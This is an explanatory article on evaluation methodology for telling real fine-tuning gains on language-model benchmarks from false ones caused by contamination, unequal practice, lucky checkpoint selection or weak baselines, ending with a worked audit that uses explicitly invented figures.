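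The harness also has to suit all candidates about equally well, and none can have an unfair advantage from leaked items. Sampling more answers cannot correct for an ill-suited harness or uneven leakage.

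## Which checks separate a real gain from a false one?

Each check catches some causes of a false gain and misses others. A control benchmark can show that a gain fails to carry over to new items, but not why it fails to. Other checks test for leaked data, unequal practice, lucky selection or a badly prompted baseline.

### Control benchmarks for mathematics, instructions and code

A control for MATH-500 needs problems that the model cannot have memorised, which can be made by altering existing ones. For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve PhD students rewrote 279 of the hardest MATH problems in two ways. The simple version keeps the solution method but changes the answer. The hard version changes only a few words but requires a different method.

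In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three are picked at random. The probability that the three are sitting together is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in order, and the second presenter has to sit next to both the first and the third. When the three sit together, only a third of the possible orders meet this condition, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed the hard version in 10 of 20 attempts, and in about three of the ten failures it had solved the original problem instead.

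The simple versions are good at exposing remembered answers. MetaMath-13B, an older model, solved 32.3 percent of the originals from MATH's training set but only 7.3 percent of their simple versions. On test set problems, it solved 5.2 percent of the originals and 7.8 percent of the simple versions. However, a good score on the simple versions does not rule out a leak, because a model that has learned the method from a leaked solution can apply it to new numbers.

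All 18 models in the study did worse on the hard versions. These are harder by design, so a lower score is not evidence of memorisation. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by hand and estimated that memorised methods caused 40 percent of o1-mini's errors and 25 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

For IFEval, the obvious control is IFBench. For MBPP+, one candidate is LBPP, which Matton and colleagues built with writers experienced in competitive programming. The writers could not copy exercises from the web, and reviewers rejected about a third of their proposals. Another candidate is LiveCodeBench, which collects dated problems from programming contests, so a tester can use only those newer than the model. LiveCodeBench's sixth version has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents.

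### Which controls are still fresh?

Whether a control is fresh depends on the model being tested. A problem published after a model's weights were released cannot be in its original training data, so for open models the release date is a safe limit even if the developer gives no training cutoff. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, found no stated cutoff for Qwen or DeepSeek models.

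Asking a model for its training cutoff is not a reliable substitute for a documented date. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, got three different cutoff dates from DeepSeek's model, ranging from July 2023 to July 2024. It used contest problems from at least 30 days after the latest documented cutoff among its models, but could not rule out undocumented exposure.

The fine-tuning data also has to be older than the control. If a 2026 model wrote the example solutions, they may include problems that could not have been in the 2024 base model's training data.

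| Control | Paired with | Newest items | Main weakness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | MATH-500 | 2026 | Only 30 problems |
| MATH-Perturb | MATH-500 | February 2025 | Small models score about 10% on the hard version |
| IFBench | IFEval | July 2025 | Similar constraints are available for training |
| LBPP | MBPP+ | 2024 | Public for two years, and only 161 tasks |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | MBPP+ | April 2025 | Much harder than MBPP+ for small models |

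Most of the controls in the table are still fresh for a model released in September 2024, such as Qwen2.5, if the fine-tuning data doesn't include them. LBPP may not be fresh, and only the later LiveCodeBench problems are. For a model released in late 2026, every control in the table could be in the training data. Some of the newest models have training cutoffs in June 2026, so a fresh test for them can cover only a few months of problems.

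LiveCodeBench is also close to its ceiling for the strongest models. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* leaderboard (2026) shows a top score of 90.5 percent as of 1 September 2026, and the company no longer tests new models on the benchmark. LiveCodeBench can still separate weaker models, since GPT-4o mini scores 26.4 percent. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a continuously updated alternative, but its problems come from olympiads and other contests and would probably be too hard for most models tested with MBPP+.

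### When the control is harder

As with IFBench, a lower score on a control may only reflect different tasks. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) makes this point about newer coding benchmarks.

In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models on forecasting questions whose outcomes became known only after each model's training cutoff, so none of the answers could have leaked. Four of the models still did significantly better on the earlier questions, which an auditor would normally take as a sign of leakage. The likely reason is that models have more information about events close to their cutoff. Mathematics does not go out of date like this, but later contests may be harder, which would produce the same pattern.

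One of their remedies is to compare the suspect model with a clean one:

estimated leakage = (suspect model's drop from old to new items) − (clean model's drop).

This works if the new items would affect both models equally without the leak. Zhang and Stadie warn that too weak a clean model can make the leak look larger than it is.

The results from *MATH-Perturb* show that a small control gives only weak evidence of leakage. On the 115 problems from MATH's test set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 4.3 points lower on the simple rewrites than on the originals, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1.7 points higher. The difference between these changes puts the estimated leakage at 6 points, but that is only seven problems and could easily be chance. Llama may also be partly contaminated.

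The natural check for a fine-tuned model is to compare it with the model it started from and see whether the gain on MATH-500 also appears on the control. If the control is much harder, even a real gain may be too small to see. If fine-tuning raises a MATH-500 score from 64 to 70 percent, the odds of solving a problem rise from 64:36 to 70:30, a factor of 1.31. The same increase in odds on a harder control would raise a score of 10 percent to 12.7 percent, or a score of 3 percent to 3.9 percent.

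On 279 problems, a score near 10 percent has to rise by about 3.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the control would probably not show this improvement. A multiple-choice control has the same problem when the model scores close to random guessing. The best control has as many items as possible and a starting-model score between about 30 and 70 percent.

### Giving every model the same practice

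*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them, to correct for some models having had more practice than others with that type of task.

"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning them on the same task data. For GSM8K, each model was fine-tuned on about 600,000 mathematics examples, and for MMLU, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests. Before fine-tuning, models trained after November 2023 scored 19.1 points higher on GSM8K and 7.3 points higher on MMLU than older models trained with the same amount of computation. Afterwards, the difference was about half a point on each test and not statistically significant.

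Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also deliberately created an advantage to test whether the method would remove it. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the mathematics data, which put them 22.3 points ahead of the originals on GSM8K. After both groups received the same further training, the gap fell to 0.6 points.

Another of their experiments suggests that practice with the format mattered more than leaked questions. On ARC, a school science test, newer models had no advantage when the harness scored how probable each answer was as a continuation of the question. When the same questions were multiple choice with lettered options, newer models led by 12 points. Leaked questions should have helped newer models in both formats.

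The method assumes that the shared training is long enough to make differences in earlier practice irrelevant and uses data suited to the test. It worked less well on the hardest MATH problems, where the newer models' lead fell only from 1.6 to 1.3 points. The researchers suspect the training data contained too little of the mathematical notation used in MATH. They did not try the method on IFEval or on coding tests.

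This check also takes a lot of compute. Fine-tuning all the models took about 10,000 hours on H100 GPUs, or roughly 180 hours per model. Nor does it remove contamination. Kocyigit and Yildirim found that fine-tuning on clean data can bring back the advantage from an old leak.

A fine-tuner can apply this method by giving the original model and the fine-tuned one the same further training. If the fine-tuned model stays ahead, the first round added something that the further training does not. If the lead disappears, the gain may still be real, because someone who uses the model without further training still benefits from the first round. But the result would not support a claim that the new recipe is better than a standard dataset.

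### Detecting contamination without the training data

Few developers publish their training data, so several methods test the model itself for signs of contamination. The partial-prompt audit of Qwen is one. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) introduced another, CoDeC, which needs no generated answers.

CoDeC measures how well the model predicts a test item with and without another item from the same benchmark in front of it. For the divisor problem, the model first reads the question alone, and the program records the average log-probability of its tokens. The model then reads a different MATH-500 problem followed by the divisor problem, and the program records the same average for the divisor problem only. The change is

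Δ = (average log-probability with the extra item) − (average without it).

If the benchmark is new to the model, the extra item provides examples of its usual style and vocabulary, so Δ is normally positive. If the model has trained on the benchmark, it has already learned the style, and the extra item can interfere with what it has memorised, so Δ is more often negative. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items with a negative Δ.

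The method takes little compute because it needs only two passes over each item, and about 100 items give a stable score. But it requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on models with known training data and report an AUC of 99.9 percent, meaning that a dataset the model had trained on almost always scored higher than one it had not seen. AUC is not an error rate, and the paper does not give the rates of false alarms and missed leaks at a fixed threshold. Nearly all the training datasets scored above 80 percent and nearly all the unseen ones below 60, so scores in between are ambiguous.

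The AUC may also overstate how well CoDeC works on benchmarks. The training datasets in this test were large collections such as Wikipedia and ArXiv, while the unseen ones were mostly benchmarks, recent books and private documents. A benchmark that appeared a few times in a huge training corpus is harder to detect. When the researchers compared competition problems from before and after several models' cutoffs, the median score differed by only 5 to 15 points.

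| Model | CoDeC score for MATH-500 questions (%) | For IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 80 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 61 | 57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 13 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-7B's contamination score for MATH-500 is only in the ambiguous range, although the partial-prompt audit found strong evidence of a leak. Qwen3-14B scores 14 percent, yet its base version completed 43.6 percent of the questions in that audit. A low score after post-training is therefore weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

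A high contamination score can also be a false alarm. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99 percent on every dataset because its chat training made it try to end the text and start a dialogue. Training on similar data also raises the score. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, its score also rose very high on questions it had not seen. A fine-tuner who trains on MATH's official training set should therefore expect a high contamination score on MATH-500, even if no test problems leaked. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano could likewise have scored 57 percent on IFEval because it was trained on the same constraint templates.

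### Separate selection, a second model family and a fair baseline

Choosing a checkpoint on one set of items and reporting its score on another removes the inflation that comes from picking a checkpoint that scored well by luck. For MATH-500, a developer can keep some MATH training problems out of the fine-tuning data, choose the checkpoint on those and run MATH-500 once at the end. This takes almost no extra work. If no other items are available, the developer can split the benchmark, but reporting on 250 problems instead of 500 raises the standard error of an 80 percent score from 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points.

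Selecting a model on one set and testing it on another does not correct for leaks, or for a harness that favours one recipe, because both can affect the two sets equally. Matton and colleagues argue that a development set is useful only if it resembles the actual use. They are replying to the argument that public benchmarks are now just development sets and that the real test is how users fare.

Repeating the fine-tuning on a second model family helps test whether a recipe depends on one model's training history. CoDeC scores can help in choosing the second model. On MATH-500, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have much lower CoDeC scores than Qwen2.5-7B, and the partial-prompt audit also found little recall in Llama. The check requires another training run. If the second model does not improve, the first gain could still be real, because the recipe may build on skills that only the first model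 has.

For a fair comparison, the developer tries the same number of prompt formats and settings on the original and fine-tuned models, then chooses the best for each using problems separate from the test. This takes no training, but the original model's best prompt may be one that helps it recall leaked problems, which would make a real gain look smaller than it is.

### A worked audit

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a small open model from 2024 and reports that its score rose from 64 to 70 percent on MATH-500, from 70 to 78 percent on IFEval and from 60 to 63 percent on MBPP+. The developer trained twenty checkpoints, kept the one with the highest mean score, and ran every test with a chat template and no worked examples. All the results below are invented.

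| Stage of the audit | MATH-500 | IFEval | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported gain | +6 | +8 | +3 |
| Checkpoint chosen on separate items | +5 | +7 | +1 |
| Original model also given its best prompt | +3 | +7 | 0 |
| Gain on the control benchmark | +3 | +1 | 0 |

**Chance and selection.** At these scores, a gain has to be about 4 points on MATH-500 and IFEval, and 5 on MBPP+, to be distinguishable from chance. The MBPP+ gain is only 11 tasks, so it was weak evidence from the start. When the developer uses separate items to choose the checkpoint, a different one is chosen and all three gains shrink, with the MBPP+ gain falling to about four tasks.

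The developer checks the baseline by giving the original model four worked examples and no chat template, which raises its MATH-500 score from 64 to 66 percent. A new prompt does not improve the fine-tuned model's score, so two of the remaining five points came from the test format. The developer then samples sixteen answers per problem from both models to measure the other three points more precisely, and the gain remains.

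As a control, the developer tests the fine-tuned model on 1,000 contest problems that are newer than both the model and the fine-tuning data and about as difficult as MATH-500. The model gains 3 points on these too, so recalled answers are unlikely to explain its gain on MATH-500. If it had gained nothing on the new problems, the MATH-500 gain would most likely have come from recall or from practice on near-duplicates of MATH-500 problems.

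The model gains 1 point on IFBench, or three prompts. It has become better at IFEval's own constraints but shows no sign of following new ones better. Its LBPP score does not change. LBPP has only 161 tasks, so this result cannot rule out a small improvement in programming, but nothing else in the audit suggests one.

The CoDeC score for MATH-500 is 70 percent before fine-tuning and 88 percent after. The first figure suggests that the original model may have seen the problems. The increase could mean that the fine-tuning data contains test problems, but it could also come from MATH's training set, which is part of that data. The developer searches the data for test problems, including semantic duplicates, and removes the few it finds. After retraining without them, the gain on the new contest problems is still 3 points.

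The same recipe raises the score of a model from a second family, Mistral, by 2 points on the new contest problems. The gain in mathematics therefore does not seem to depend on the first model's exposure to MATH-500. One run per model is too few to say how large the gain usually is.

**Equal preparation.** Finally, the developer trains the original and the fine-tuned model on the same large mathematics dataset. Both improve, and the 3-point difference disappears. The fine-tuned model is still better at mathematics than the one it started from, but a standard dataset would have improved the original model as much, so the developer has no evidence that the new recipe teaches mathematics better.
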